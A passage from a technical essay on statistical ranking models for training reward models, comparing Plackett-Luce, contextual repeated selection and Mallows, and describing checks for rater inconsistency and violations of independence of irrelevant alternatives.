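The loss is the negative logarithm of the product of these two probabilities. If τ is 1, the model is Plackett-Luce. As τ approaches 0, a group of identical responses counts as one. In the earlier example with two wordings of A, the correct scores give A a combined 75% of the choices when τ = 1, 68% when τ = 0.5, and the correct 60% when τ is near 0. The formula takes little compute, but the developer needs a reliable way to form the groups, which has the same difficulties as clone weighting.

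Contextual repeated selection needs no groups. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, give every ordered pair of items a number u_xz, the effect of z's presence on x's appeal. The chance of choosing x from a set is proportional to

exp(sum of u_xz over the other items z in the set)

These models fill each later place by applying the formula to the items that remain. In the earlier attraction example, a flawed copy of A changed the split between A and B from 50–50 to 58–38. These models reproduce this change if the copy's presence raises A's appeal by log(58/38) = 0.42 more than B's. Plackett-Luce is the special case in which an item's presence affects all the others equally.

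With n items the model needs n(n − 1) of these numbers, so Seshadri and colleagues also give a smaller version, in which u_xz is the dot product of two short vectors, t_x and c_z. A reward model could compute both vectors from a response's text. Each response would still pass through the network only once, and combining the vectors would take very little computation.

They tested the model on held-out rankings. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per ranking with vectors of length eight, where lower is better.

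| Rankings | Plackett-Luce | Contextual repeated selection | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of sushi | 14.24 | 13.47 | 22.23 |
| Dublin North election | 8.36 | 7.59 | 11.65 |
| Dublin West election | 6.36 | 5.86 | 7.21 |
| Meath election | 8.46 | 7.56 | 11.85 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 102.6 | 238.5 |
| Search results | 12.2 | 9.8 | 22.5 |

For sushi, the improvement of 0.77 means the model gave the average person's ranking about 2.2 times the probability that Plackett-Luce did. In the elections, it predicted voters' first choices no better than Plackett-Luce, but it predicted the next few much better. The Mallows model did worse than treating every order as equally likely, partly because Seshadri and colleagues had to use a shortcut to find its central ranking. Its poor fit is another reason to doubt that the Mallows losses work because they describe rankings well.

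The elections also suggest that a reward model could fit rankings better yet produce worse scores. Many voters rank one party's candidates together, and Seshadri and colleagues think the model uses this pattern. Because every voter ranks from the same list, the remaining candidates show which ones the voter has already chosen. Suppose raters rank two paraphrases, A1 and A2, together with B. A2 and B are the last two left only if a rater has put A1 first, and nearly all such raters put A2 second. The model can fit this by giving A2 a near-certain win over B. It would then predict that nearly everyone prefers A2 in a fresh comparison with B, when only 60% do.

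Two searches found no trial of nested logit or contextual repeated selection on language-model data. Related methods let a neural network compare candidates before scoring them. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) tests this on decisions made by language-model agents, keeping each candidate's representation the same with and without comparison. It cites recent work that found limited benefit from comparison in choosing among images.

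Even if a set-dependent model fits well, developers would have to decide how to use it in tuning. The usual formula for the tuned model requires one score per response, but a set-dependent model's score would also depend on which other responses the language model happened to write. A mediocre answer could get a high reward because the others were worse. Developers could learn the set's effects during training and then score each response against a fixed reference set, but the scores would depend on which reference set they chose.

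### Checking whether a correction is needed

A developer can check for the racing error without training a new reward model, by freezing the scores of a model trained on some of the prompts and finding the exponent for each stage that best predicts the rankings on the remaining prompts. The exponent for first place should also be fitted, because an overconfident reward model spaces its scores too far apart, which lowers every exponent. The racing error instead appears as a fall in the exponent from one stage to the next. Pav's package can run this check with the reward score as its only predictor, since it fits an overall scale along with the exponents for later places.

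In the three-response example, with scores from the pair loss, the best exponents are 1.08 for first place and 0.81 for second. About 500 rankings with a similar spread of scores would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each ranking can come from a different prompt, because all prompts share the same exponents.

Errors in the reward model can produce the same fall in the exponents, even when raters follow Plackett-Luce exactly. If the model underrates a response, that response will do better than expected at every stage until a rater picks it, so the error acts like persistent noise. To allow for this, the developer can simulate Plackett-Luce rankings from the frozen scores, train a second reward model on them and repeat the check. The real data would be evidence against the formula only if their exponents fell more steeply than those from the simulated data.

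The developer can't tell from a falling exponent alone what caused it, so they also need to show some raters a pair alone and others the same pair within a longer list. In the example with normal noise, the middling response beats the poor one 76.0% of the time when raters see only those two. Among raters who see all three responses and rank one of these two first, 82.6% put the middling one first, which violates IIA. Yet the middling response ranks above the poor one in 76.0% of the complete rankings, the same share as when the pair is shown alone.

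Under any model in which responses have fixed scores plus noise, including correlated noise and mixtures of tastes, one response should beat another equally often in pairs and in complete rankings. If the share changes, the likely causes are careless ranking or an effect of the other responses, and a different noise distribution can't fix either. Detecting a change from 76% to 70% would take about 850 judgements of each kind. The developer can pool prompts, but should choose the added responses so that the expected change always goes in the same direction, for example by always adding a flawed copy of the response that usually wins. Otherwise, opposite effects could cancel.

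AI judges make such experiments cheap to run, and they seem to judge differently when they see responses side by side. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) rewrote losing responses to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing their content. Four open models changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the two responses, but in only about 9% when they scored each response separately. This does not test IIA, because the response itself changed. Separate scoring also produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases where the responses were designed to be equally good, so some of its stability may come from scores too coarse to register small differences.
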